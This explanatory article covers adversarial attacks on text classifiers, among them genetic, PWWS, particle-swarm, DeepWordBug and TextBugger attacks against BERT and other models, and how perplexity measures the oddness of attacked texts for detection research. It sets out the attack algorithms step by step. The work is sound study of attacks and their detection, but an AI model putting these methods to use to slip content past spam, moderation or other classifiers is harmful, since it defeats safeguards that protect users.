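# Perplexity of adversarial text compared with original text

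## Word and character attacks on text classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or ordinary mail. An adversarial text is an edited version of an original, typically with a few words or letters changed, that the classifier labels differently although its meaning should be the same. Such edits tend to leave the text a little odd. Perplexity measures this oddness by how badly a language model predicts the text. Researchers compare the perplexity of adversarial texts with that of their originals, partly to judge the quality of attacks and partly to look for ways of detecting them. The size of the difference depends on the kind of edit, which varies considerably between attackers.

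### What counts as an adversarial text

Most of the classifiers that researchers attack are neural networks, which output a probability for each possible label and predict the most probable one. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, start from a text x that the classifier labels correctly. A second text x* is adversarial if it differs from x by only a small change and the classifier predicts a different label for x*. The model under attack is called the victim classifier.

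One of the attacked classifiers labelled a film review positive with 96.72% confidence. Replacing a single word, "funny", with "laughable" changed the label to negative, with 74.78% confidence. The table shows a fragment of that review. Its last row illustrates a character edit, which swaps two letters of the same word.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | this movie was funny as hell |
| Word edit | this movie was laughable as hell |
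| Character edit | this movie was fnuny as hell |

An attack is valid only if human readers still give the edited text the original's correct label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that guesses the gender of the person in a sentence. Changing "she" to "he" changes the prediction, but it also changes the correct answer. The word "laughable" may raise the same problem, because it is usually an insult when applied to a film.

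### Why text needs discrete edits

Research on adversarial inputs began with images. A pixel is a number, so an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, without a person noticing. This doesn't work directly on words, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that a reader can see every change to a text, however small.

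Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, which an attacker could shift. But the shifted numbers generally don't correspond to any word, and the nearest real word may be a bad replacement. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) observed in *TEXTBUGGER* that "better" is a close neighbour of "worst" in some embeddings, because the two words appear in similar sentences. So attackers swap whole words or alter individual letters, then check how the classifier responds. The attacks below are called black-box because they need only the probabilities that the classifier returns for each text the attacker submits.

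### Candidate set and search

Zang and colleagues divide a word-level attack into two parts. The attacker first fixes a set of allowed replacements for each word, called the candidate set, and then searches for a combination of them that changes the victim model's label.

The search is necessary because there are so many possible combinations. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count (T + 1)^W − 1 possible edited texts for a text of W words with T candidate replacements per word, since each word can also stay as it is. For a 17-word sentence with three candidates per word, that is about 17 billion. An attacker can try only a small fraction of these, and each trial takes one query to the victim model.

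The candidate set has a more direct effect on how the finished text reads. The search can only combine words already on the candidate lists, so if the lists contain awkward synonyms, the adversarial text will too.

### Two datasets and two measures

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of English film reviews labelled positive or negative. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences, which average 17 words according to Zang and colleagues. IMDB holds 50,000 full reviews from the film website of that name. Li and colleagues report an average length of 216 words for IMDB, Zang and colleagues 234, and Ren and colleagues 326, because each team splits and trims the text differently. The attacked texts are often shorter. Alzantot and colleagues cut IMDB reviews to 100 words, and Zang and colleagues used only inputs of 10 to 100 words.

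The success rate of an attack is the share of attempts that produce a text the victim classifier mislabels. Researchers usually start only from texts that the victim classifies correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. The modification rate is the share of words in a text that the attack changes. One changed word is about 6% of an average SST-2 sentence but less than half a per cent of an average IMDB review. Most attackers also set a ceiling on the modification rate and count anything above it as a failure, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling.

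### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack around an operation called Perturb, which changes one word of a text.

1. Perturb picks a word at random. Words with many close neighbours in the embedding are likelier picks, and articles and prepositions are off limits.
2. It lists the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any beyond a fixed distance. The embedding is GloVe, a widely used public set of word vectors, which the researchers first adjusted so that near neighbours would be synonyms rather than antonyms.
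3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the sentence, scores the result with a language model, and keeps the four words that fit the context best.
4. Of these four it inserts the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker is aiming for.

The search imitates natural selection. It begins with 60 copies of the original, each with one change by Perturb. A copy's fitness is the probability that the victim model gives to the target label. If the fittest copy receives that label, the attack ends. Otherwise the fittest copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 children fill the other places. Each child has two parents, drawn with probability proportional to their fitness. At each position, the child takes the word from either parent with equal probability (crossover), and Perturb then changes one more word (mutation). The attack fails if it has not succeeded after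 20 generations.

Against a sentiment classifier on IMDB, the attack was allowed to change at most 20% of the words in a text. It succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Perturb alone, applied greedily without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. In one example, replacing "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and making three other replacements changed the classifier's label from negative to positive.

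Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the adversarial reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Zang and colleagues found much lower agreement when they ran the same attack on SST-2. Annotators gave the correct label to 65.5% of the texts when the attack targeted one classifier and 74.5% when it targeted another, compared with 90.0% for unedited sentences. A 17-word sentence gives the reader little evidence of the writer's opinion beyond the changed words, which may account for part of the gap.

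### PWWS

Ren and colleagues' attack, probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), takes candidate replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For a name, such as that of a person or place, it also adds the most common name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the same label as the original.

The search is greedy, and what distinguishes it is the order in which it replaces words. For each word w_i, the attack tries every candidate and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. Call this drop ΔP_i. Next it measures the saliency of the word, S_i, which is the drop in the same probability when a marker for "unknown word" stands in place of w_i. The priority of the word is then

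H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_n)).

The attack sorts the words by H and makes the replacements in that order until the label changes.

The saliency weight has a limited effect on the order in which words are replaced. All the S_i share the same starting probability, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and one word's softmax weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. When two words' ΔP values differ by more than that factor, ΔP alone determines their order. The attack computes every score once, on the original text, which saves queries but ignores any interaction between replacements.

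PWWS changed few words on IMDB, where its average modification rate was 3.81% against a convolutional network and 3.38% against a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a network that processes a text word by word in both directions. The rate was higher, between 17% and 19%, on a set of news stories with four topic labels. Even a small edit can change a review's meaning, though. In one very negative review, the only change put a 7 into the reviewer's score of 1/10, apparently through the rule for names, and the classifier then labelled the review positive with 89.77% confidence.

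### The particle-swarm attack

Zang and colleagues take their candidate replacement words from HowNet, a hand-made database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and some sense of one has exactly the same sememes as some sense of the other. On SST-2, this method supplied 11 candidates on average, compared with 3.3 for the genetic attack's method and 3.1 for WordNet. For "pie" in one sentence, WordNet had no synonym, while HowNet gave more than 60 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "chocolate". These words do not mean the same thing as "pie", but the difference may not matter for judging whether a review is favourable.

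The search adapts particle swarm optimisation. Each of 60 particles is a complete edited version of the text, scored by the probability the classifier gives the target label. Every particle starts as the original with one random replacement. The attack records the best version each particle has reached and the best in the whole swarm. It stops when the classifier assigns the target label to any particle, or after 20 rounds.

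In the usual form of the method a particle moves through continuous space, and its velocity is a speed. Here the velocity v_d belongs to word position d and governs the probability of a change there. Let x_d be the particle's current word at that position, p_d the word in the particle's own best version and g_d the word in the swarm's best version. The update is

v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)],

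where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds, so that early velocities depend mostly on past ones and later velocities mostly on the best versions.

In the first stage of the position update, the particle moves towards its own best version with probability P_i. If it moves, each position takes the word from that version with probability sigmoid(v_d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d)). In the second stage, the particle does the same with the swarm's best version, with probability P_g. P_i falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds while P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles shift from exploring separately to converging. The particle then mutates, through a random replacement, with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is its modification rate, so a text with a tenth of its words changed mutates with probability 0.8 and a text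 with half of them changed never does.

The signs in the published velocity rule are probably a mistake, since reversing the two values of I would fit the stated aim better. With v_d = 0 and ω = 0.8, a position where the current word differs from both best versions gets a new velocity of −0.4 and a 0.40 chance of copying the better word. Where the words already agree, and copying changes nothing, the chance is 0.60.

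Zang and colleagues ran all three attacks against BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers commonly adapt for classification. They discarded any text with a modification rate above 25%.

| Attack | Success, SST-2 | Success, IMDB | Modification rate, SST-2 | Modification rate, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 66.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| PWWS | 64.6% | 73.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 91.2% | 98.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |

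Most of the particle swarm's advantage seems to come from its candidate replacements. Yoo and colleagues ran several searches on the same candidate sets, attacking BERT on Yelp reviews. With HowNet candidates, the genetic, PWWS and particle-swarm searches all succeeded on 89% to 97% of texts, while with embedding neighbours none passed 48%. The filters on meaning differed somewhat between the sets, so the comparison is imperfect. A plain greedy search, which tries every single replacement and keeps the best one at each step, beat the genetic search on all three candidate sets and PWWS on two. The particle swarm did best on every set, but with HowNet candidates it made about 62,000 queries per text, against 3,700 for the greedy search.

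### Character-level attacks

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them. It ranks words by their influence on the prediction, for instance by comparing the classifier's output on the text up to and including a word with its output on the same text without that word. It then edits the highest-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem") or by substituting ("Texm"), deleting ("Tem") or inserting ("Tezam") a letter.

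Misspelling works on word-based classifiers because they have a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 entries, so a random misspelling almost never produces another word in the dictionary. A person still recognises "Taem", but the classifier receives only the "unknown" embedding. The choice of misspelling operation should therefore hardly matter, and the experiments support this.

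DeepWordBug's headline results depend on a large number of edits. With 30 letter edits per text, it cut a classifier's accuracy on news stories from 90.5% to 24.8%. Those stories average about 41 words, and the published algorithm makes all 30 edits even if the label changes sooner. At one edit per word, that would misspell nearly three quarters of an average story.

TextBugger, the attack of Li and colleagues, is more economical. It has five operations:

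- insert a space ("foolish" becomes "f oolish")
- delete a letter ("folish")
- swap two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh")
- replace a letter with a look-alike or with its neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish")
- replace the whole word with a near neighbour in an embedding ("silly")

The last of these substitutes a whole word, so TextBugger combines character and word attacks. For each important word, it tries all five edits and keeps the one that most lowers the target classifier's confidence in the correct label. It stops as soon as the label changes, and fails if an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls too low. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time against Amazon's commercial sentiment service, changing 1.2% of the words.

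Ren and colleagues left DeepWordBug out of their comparison, reasoning that a spelling checker can easily undo its edits, but character attacks are still used as test cases. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP* (2023), Ge, Hu and Zhao ran DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the three word-level attacks on SST-2 and IMDB against a convolutional network, a BiLSTM and BERT. This produced 20,981 adversarial texts, one of the larger collections for comparing perplexity before and after an attack.

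### Later attacks

These five attacks date from 2018 and 2019, but newer ones reuse their parts. The attack in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) finds influential words with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and swaps them for WordNet synonyms until the label changes. The larger change has been in where the candidate replacements come from. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes two attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE, in which BERT generates the candidates from the surrounding words, so they fit their context from the start.

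## How perplexity is defined and calculated

A language model can measure how well a replacement word fits its context. It assigns a probability to each token in a text, which is a whole word or a piece of one, given the tokens before it. To measure an attacked review, researchers run it through a language model other than the victim classifier, often GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This scoring model's output depends only on the words of the review, not on its label.

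### From probabilities to perplexity

Let a text x consist of N tokens, t_1 to t_N. At each position i, the scoring model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the calculation uses only the probability of the token that actually appears there, p(t_i | t_1…t_{i−1}). The product of these N probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that this probability shrinks with every further token, so long texts get low probabilities even when they are well written. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the N tokens.

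1. Take the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
2. Convert it to a surprisal, s_i = −ln p(t_i | t_1…t_{i−1}). With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.91.
3. Average the surprisals over the N tokens. The result is the cross-entropy of the text.
4. Raise e to the power of that average.

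In one line, with the sum running over all N tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(t_i | t_1…t_{i−1}))

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 and 1.39 nats, the average is 2.07, and the perplexity is e^2.07, or 7.95.

The same number comes out without any logarithms. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the formula simplifies to

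PPL(x) = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where p_i is short for the probability of token i. The N-th root of a product of N numbers is their geometric mean, and perplexity is therefore the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example the product is 0.00025, its fourth root is 0.126, and 1/0.126 is again 7.95. Programs use the logarithmic form because the raw product soon becomes too small to store. A 200-token text with an average (geometric) token probability of 0.02 has a probability of about 10^−340, which an ordinary 64-bit number can't represent.

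A single token with probability zero would make the perplexity infinite. This was a problem for older models, which counted word sequences in a corpus and gave zero probability to any sequence that did not appear there. Models like GPT-2 avoid it, partly because they can build any string out of smaller known pieces. The scoring model therefore receives a misspelling such as "fnuny" as a few odd fragments.

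Perplexity is defined for models that process text in one direction. BERT was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, and Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* states that perplexity is not well defined for such models.

### An effective number of choices

Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. A model that gives each of V possible tokens the same probability, 1/V, has a perplexity of exactly V on any text. A model that gives each correct token probability 1 has a perplexity of 1. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* treats these as the two boundary cases.

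Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. The second model's average uncertainty about the next word is less than that of a choice between two equally likely words, even though all three words are still possible at every step.

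A perplexity of 8 doesn't mean that the model would guess the next word correctly one time in eight. For example, if an event has two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its perplexity, based on the expected surprisal, is 1.38. The inverse of that is 0.72, but always guessing the likelier outcome would be correct 90% of the time.

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect perplexity as long as steps 2 and 4 use the same one. Information theorists prefer base 2, which gives surprisals in bits, each 1.44 times the figure in nats. In the four-token example, the average becomes 2.99 bits, and 2^2.99 is again 7.95. The base does affect cross-entropy, so a published value can't be interpreted without its unit. A cross-entropy of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 20 if it is in nats and 8 if it is in bits.

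### Origins in speech recognition

Perplexity comes from speech recognition research at IBM in the 1970s. A recogniser has to find the word string W that most likely produced a stretch of sound A. Frederick Jelinek, who led the work, wrote this as choosing the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). The first factor concerns acoustics. The second, which the language model supplies, is the probability that a speaker would utter those words at all. A task is easier when few words can plausibly come next, so the group needed a measure of how many could.

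In *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977) proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice" than vocabulary size or branching factor, the number of words a grammar allows at each point. They gave counterexamples to both of those measures. Two of the tasks they compared had almost the same vocabulary size, 1,000 and 1,011 words, but perplexities per word of 21.11 and 6.41.

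A task's perplexity can be much smaller than its vocabulary. In the table of tasks in *Performance vs. Perplexity*, recognising spoken digits has a vocabulary of 11 and a perplexity of 11, since any digit can follow any other, while enquiries about air travel use 1,800 words but have a perplexity of only 12. Error rates also depend on how clearly people speak and how alike the likely words sound. In the same table, conversational speech had a perplexity of 100 to 150 and an error rate of 30%, while dictated newspaper text had a perplexity of 200 to 250 and an error rate of 15%.

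Perplexity depends on both a model and a text. Language modelling research normally compares models on the same text, and the model with the lowest perplexity is the best. Jurafsky and Martin report three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on the same 1.5 million words. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignores context, 170 for the one that looks at the previous word and 109 for the one that looks at the previous two. Research on adversarial text instead keeps the scoring model the same and compares texts, so a higher perplexity means that the text is less predictable to that model.

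### The cross-entropy of a text and the entropy of a source

Entropy, which is easy to confuse with cross-entropy, is a property of a source, the process that generates the outcomes. It is the average surprisal of all possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin borrow the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The entropy is 2 bits, the same as for a race between four equally matched horses. The surprisal of a single race's result is 1 bit if the favourite wins and 6 bits if one of the last four does.

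Entropy is calculated from the true probabilities, whereas the cross-entropy of a text is the average surprisal of the tokens that happen to be in it, under a model that only approximates those probabilities. If the source behaves regularly enough (technically, if it is stationary and ergodic), the cross-entropy of a very long sample settles at a value no lower than the entropy. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used this in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They built a model that predicts each word from the two before it, measured its cross-entropy on a balanced sample of English, and concluded that the entropy of printed English is at most 1.75 bits per character.

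The perplexity of an adversarial text describes only that text under the scoring model used. It doesn't support conclusions about English in general. A 17-word sentence is far too short for the long-run result to apply, and it isn't a sample of ordinary English because the attacker chose some of its words for their effect on a classifier.

### What an edit adds

Now suppose an attacker replaces the third token of the four-token text with a less likely word, lowering the probability at that position from 0.05 to 0.001. The fourth token stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.1 because the words before it have changed.

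| | Probability, original | Surprisal, original | Probability, edited | Surprisal, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Token 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Token 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 8.29 | | 13.12 |
| Average | | 2.07 | | 3.28 |
| Perplexity | | 7.95 | | 26.6 |

The first two rows are identical because the scoring model reads from left to right, so an edit can't affect the probability of any earlier token. The edit adds 4.83 nats in total, 3.91 from the replaced token and 0.92 from the token after it.

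Write S(x) for the total surprisal of a text, so that ln PPL(x) = S(x)/N. Let x* be the adversarial text made from x, and suppose that both have N tokens. The perplexity gap, which is the logarithm of the adversarial text's perplexity minus that of the original, is then

ln PPL(x*) − ln PPL(x) = (S(x*) − S(x)) / N.

The gap equals the added surprisal divided by the number of tokens. In the example it is 4.83/4, or 1.21, so the perplexity rose by a factor of e^1.21, or 3.34. Equivalently, the edit made the whole text 125 times less probable (4.83 is the natural logarithm of 125), and the ratio of the perplexities is the fourth root of 125 because the text has four tokens.

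The division by N has a large effect. Here is the same edit, with the same 4.83 added nats, in texts of three lengths.

| Tokens in the text | Perplexity gap | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.21 | 3.34 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

An average SST-2 sentence is close in length to the middle row of the table, and an average IMDB review is close to the last row. One unlikely word noticeably raises the perplexity of a sentence but raises that of a full review by only about 2%, so some detectors compute perplexity over short windows of a text.

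Attackers usually have to change more words in a longer text, though, which offsets part of the dilution. If each word is one token and each changed word adds d nats on average, including its effect on the words after it, the gap in log perplexity is the modification rate times d, regardless of the number of words. At the particle-swarm attack's rates against BERT, 8.2% on SST-2 and 3.7% on IMDB, a d of 4.83 would raise the perplexity by about 49% and 20%. These figures are only illustrative, because the real d depends on the candidate set and the scoring model. But they suggest that an attack will tend to show a smaller gap on long reviews than on single sentences, even when its replacements are just as clumsy.

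### When the edit changes the number of tokens

The identity above needs equal token counts, and many edits don't preserve them. A rare synonym may consist of two tokens where the original word was one, and a misspelled word usually breaks into several pieces. Let ΔS be the added surprisal, k the number of extra tokens and H the cross-entropy of the original text. Then

perplexity gap = (ΔS − kH) / (N + k).

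When k = 0, this reduces to the earlier identity. When k > 0, perplexity rises if the k extra tokens add more total surprisal than k average tokens of the original, and falls if they add less.

Suppose the attacker's replacement word in the four-token example splits into three tokens, and the total added surprisal is still 4.83 nats. The text now has six tokens, and its perplexity is exp(13.12/6), or 8.9, compared with 7.95 for the original. If the word splits into four tokens, the perplexity is 6.5, lower than before the attack. In both cases the text is 125 times less probable than the original. Because perplexity is averaged over tokens, it can understate how unusual an edit is when the edit splits words into more tokens, and in principle it can even fall.

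The effect is easiest to see when the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is used on a script it was not designed for. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), which compares ways to evaluate language models across languages, tests GPT-2 on the same sentences in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. GPT-2, which is essentially an English model, picked the grammatical sentence of a pair 97% of the time in English and 43% of the time in Russian, which is worse than guessing. Yet its perplexity per token was lowest in Russian, because the tokenizer splits the unfamiliar script into many small pieces and the larger token count lowers the average.

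One remedy is to compare total surprisal without dividing by the number of tokens. In the main experiment of *Apples to Apples?*, which used 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, the number of tokens had a rank correlation of −0.93 with perplexity. Its correlation with the total surprisal of a sentence was −0.19, which is not significant. For two texts that differ by a few words, the difference in total surprisal, S(x*) − S(x), is a fair measure of the edit's effect, even if the token count changes. It is less suitable for unrelated texts, because total surprisal grows with the amount of text.

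A second remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens. Swapping two letters turns "funny" into "fnuny" and may turn one token into three, but both words have five letters. For a letter swap, the gap in average surprisal per character is therefore again exactly the added surprisal divided by the text's length in characters.

### When two figures are comparable

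Published perplexities for the same attack can differ several-fold even when the texts are the same, and the most obvious reason is that the scoring models differ. The perplexities of the three *Wall Street Journal* models above differed by a factor of nine on identical text. Perplexity depends on a model's training data as well as its design. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses word-level perplexities from several models to find false statements in generated answers, rescales each model's perplexities for the answer using the mean and standard deviation of its perplexities for the question. Without such rescaling, an adversarial text's perplexity under one model can't be meaningfully compared with the original's perplexity under another.

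Even models of equal quality will give different perplexities if they use different tokenizers. Jurafsky and Martin say that two models' perplexities can be compared only if their vocabularies are identical. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate the problem with untrained models that treat all tokens as equally likely. Such a model's perplexity equals its vocabulary size, so one with 10,000 tokens appears five times better than one with 50,000.

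Many researchers get around this by averaging over characters or bytes. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) uses the cross-entropy per character, in bits. Perplexity per byte is the ordinary perplexity raised to the power 1/η, where η is the average number of bytes per token, as set out in the paper on *zip2zip* (2025), a method for adapting a model's tokens to the text at hand. The resulting numbers are much smaller. In the *zip2zip* evaluation, two of Microsoft's Phi models scored between 1.47 and 1.88 per byte before any modification. In 1977, Jelinek and colleagues reported a task with a perplexity of 21.11 per word but 2.14 per phone, the unit of speech sound. Differences in perplexity also shrink, so at four bytes per token, an edit that doubles the perplexity per token raises the perplexity per byte by only 19%.

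Schaeffer and Koyejo show that measuring per byte is not neutral either. Their untrained models score differently per byte depending on vocabulary size, with the best score on English web text at around 24,000 tokens. This is a serious problem for ranking language models, but it matters less in studies of attacks, where one model with one tokenizer normally scores both the original and the adversarial text.

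Software also differs in how it treats the first token, which has no context. The standard GPT-2 code in Hugging Face's library leaves that token out and averages surprisal over the remaining N − 1. In the four-token example, this changes the perplexities from 7.95 and 26.6 to 9.28 and 46.4, so the edit multiplies the perplexity by 5.0 instead of 3.34. An edit to the first word is largely missed, because only its effect on later tokens counts. A researcher can avoid this by placing a special start marker before the text, which gives the first real token some context. Spaces can matter too, because GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a word differently when a space precedes it, according to the documentation of the *GPT-2 language model perplexity class* in TextFlint, a toolkit that checks altered texts against their originals. For example, "Hello" at the start of a text is a different token from "Hello"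 after a space.

Text length affects perplexity in another way besides diluting the effect of an edit. The first few tokens of a text tend to have high surprisal because the model has little context for predicting them, and *Ask a Local* leaves up to five of them out of its rescaling for this reason. They contribute a lot to the average in a 17-word sentence but little in a 230-word review, so SST-2 sentences would tend to have higher perplexities than IMDB reviews even if the same people had written them in the same style.

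GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the perplexity of a longer text depends on how the scorer splits it. Hugging Face ran GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the model, over a test set of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity was 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped by half, which gave almost every token at least 512 tokens of context. An earlier edition of the Hugging Face guide gives 19.64 and 16.53 for nominally the same calculation, so differences of a few per cent between two laboratories may come only from the script. Most film reviews fit into one block, so the choice of how to split a text does not affect them.

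Reported perplexity also depends on how researchers combine many texts into one number. If two original texts have perplexities of 20 and 500, their arithmetic mean is 260. Averaging the two cross-entropies and then taking the exponential gives the geometric mean, which is 100. Pooling all the tokens gives longer texts more weight, so if the first text has 180 tokens and the second has 20, the result is 28.

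The choice of mean affects how large an attack's effect appears. If an attack doubles the first text's perplexity to 40 and leaves the second's unchanged, the arithmetic mean rises from 260 to 270, or 4%. If it doubles the second text's perplexity instead, the mean rises to 510, or 96%. The geometric mean rises from 100 to 141 in both cases, because a doubling has the same effect on it whatever the text's original perplexity. The logarithm of the factor by which it rises equals the average perplexity gap over the pairs. Arithmetic means mostly reflect the few texts with the highest perplexities, and the average gap can't be calculated from those of the original and adversarial texts.

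## Measured perplexity of original and adversarial texts

Ge and colleagues built their 2023 collection of 20,981 adversarial texts to measure how much attacks raise perplexity. They randomly drew 1,000 texts from the SST-2 test set, averaging 18 words, and 1,000 from the IMDB test set, averaging 162 words. They paired each successful adversarial text with its original and used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of both.

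### Thirty comparisons

Adversarial texts had higher mean perplexity than the originals in all 30 combinations of five attacks, three victim classifiers and two datasets. The table shows the results against BERT, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns hold test statistics, explained below.

| Dataset | Attack | Original | Adversarial | Effect size | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
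| SST-2 | TextBugger | 324 (602) | 1,087 (1,513) | 1.66 | 10^202 |
| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 318 (569) | 851 (599) | 1.62 | 10^143 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 316 (616) | 927 (2,212) | 1.33 | 10^182 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 317 (618) | 793 (2,230) | 1.25 | 10^151 |
| SST-2 | Particle swarm | 353 (672) | 872 (2,197) | 1.27 | 10^115 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 86 (42) | 219 (183) | 1.31 | 10^229 |
| IMDB | DeepWordBug | 89 (40) | 138 (64) | 1.87 | 10^77 |
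| IMDB | Genetic | 87 (43) | 163 (97) | 1.56 | 10^243 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 93 (51) | 185 (128) | 1.32 | 10^69 |
| IMDB | Particle swarm | 93 (53) | 128 (83) | 1.14 | 10^28 |

The results against the other two classifiers were similar. The adversarial texts had a mean perplexity between 734 and 1,148 on SST-2 and between 119 and 150 on IMDB. Across all 30 combinations, mean perplexity rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 on SST-2 and 1.3 to 2.5 on IMDB.

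### Effect sizes and Bayes factors

A few very odd texts could raise the mean, so Ge and colleagues also tested how consistent the rise was, using the natural logarithm of perplexity. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, which expresses an average difference in units of standard deviation. For paired texts, one version of it is the mean perplexity gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. The value for the genetic attack against BERT on SST-2 sentences is 1.33. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 91% of the adversarial texts have a higher perplexity than their originals. The 30 values range from 1.10 to 1.91, which corresponds to between 86% and 97%.

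The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses. Under H0 the adversarial text's perplexity is no higher than the original's, and under H1 it is higher. The factor is

BF = P(data | H1) / P(data | H0),

so a value of 100 means that the measurements are 100 times more probable under H1. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, anything above 100 is extreme evidence. The smallest of the 30 factors is 10^28.

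These enormous Bayes factors partly reflect the number of texts. On IMDB, TextBugger's attack on the BiLSTM and the particle swarm attack on BERT have almost the same effect size, 1.13 and 1.14, but their Bayes factors are 10^172 and 10^28. For n pairs the factor is roughly (1 + d²)^(n/2), so the first test must have had about 960 pairs and the second about 160. Bayes factors this large show that the rise in perplexity isn't due to chance in sampling, but they don't measure how big the rise is.

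Ge and colleagues don't specify which version of Cohen's d the table contains, but the same formula helps to settle it. Solving for n in each of the 30 tests and adding the results gives about 11,000 pairs for SST-2 and 9,700 for IMDB. The published totals are 11,270 and 9,711, so the effect sizes are almost certainly paired. Ge and colleagues call them all "huge", but the convention that 0.8 is large was meant for a difference between two separate groups, relative to the spread within each group. A paired d can be large even when the two groups overlap heavily, which matters for a detector that has no original to compare with.

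Ge and colleagues also pooled the pairs for each dataset. The effect sizes were 1.31 for SST-2, 1.22 for IMDB and 1.12 for the two together, and the Bayes factors were infinite. By the formula above, the one for SST-2 would be around 10^2,400, which is too large for ordinary software to represent. The pooled tests treat the pairs as independent, but many aren't, because 11,270 of them come from at most 1,000 different SST-2 sentences.

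### Skewed distributions

On SST-2, the adversarial texts that the particle swarm attack generated against the convolutional network had a mean perplexity of 1,134 and a standard deviation of 9,998. With roughly 640 pairs in that test, a single text with a perplexity of 250,000 would be enough to produce that standard deviation and would add about 400 to the mean.

Ge and colleagues did not publish averages of the logarithms, so the average perplexity gap is unknown. But if the logarithms follow a bell curve, the median perplexity is the mean divided by √(1 + (SD/mean)²), where SD is the standard deviation. This gives the following rough medians for the attacks on BERT.

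| Attack | SST-2, original to adversarial | Factor | IMDB, original to adversarial | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 154 to 634 | 4.1 | 77 to 168 | 2.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 155 to 696 | 4.5 | 81 to 126 | 1.6 |
| Genetic | 144 to 358 | 2.5 | 78 to 140 | 1.8 |
| PWWS | 145 to 266 | 1.8 | 82 to 152 | 1.9 |
| Particle swarm | 164 to 322 | 2.0 | 81 to 107 | 1.3 |

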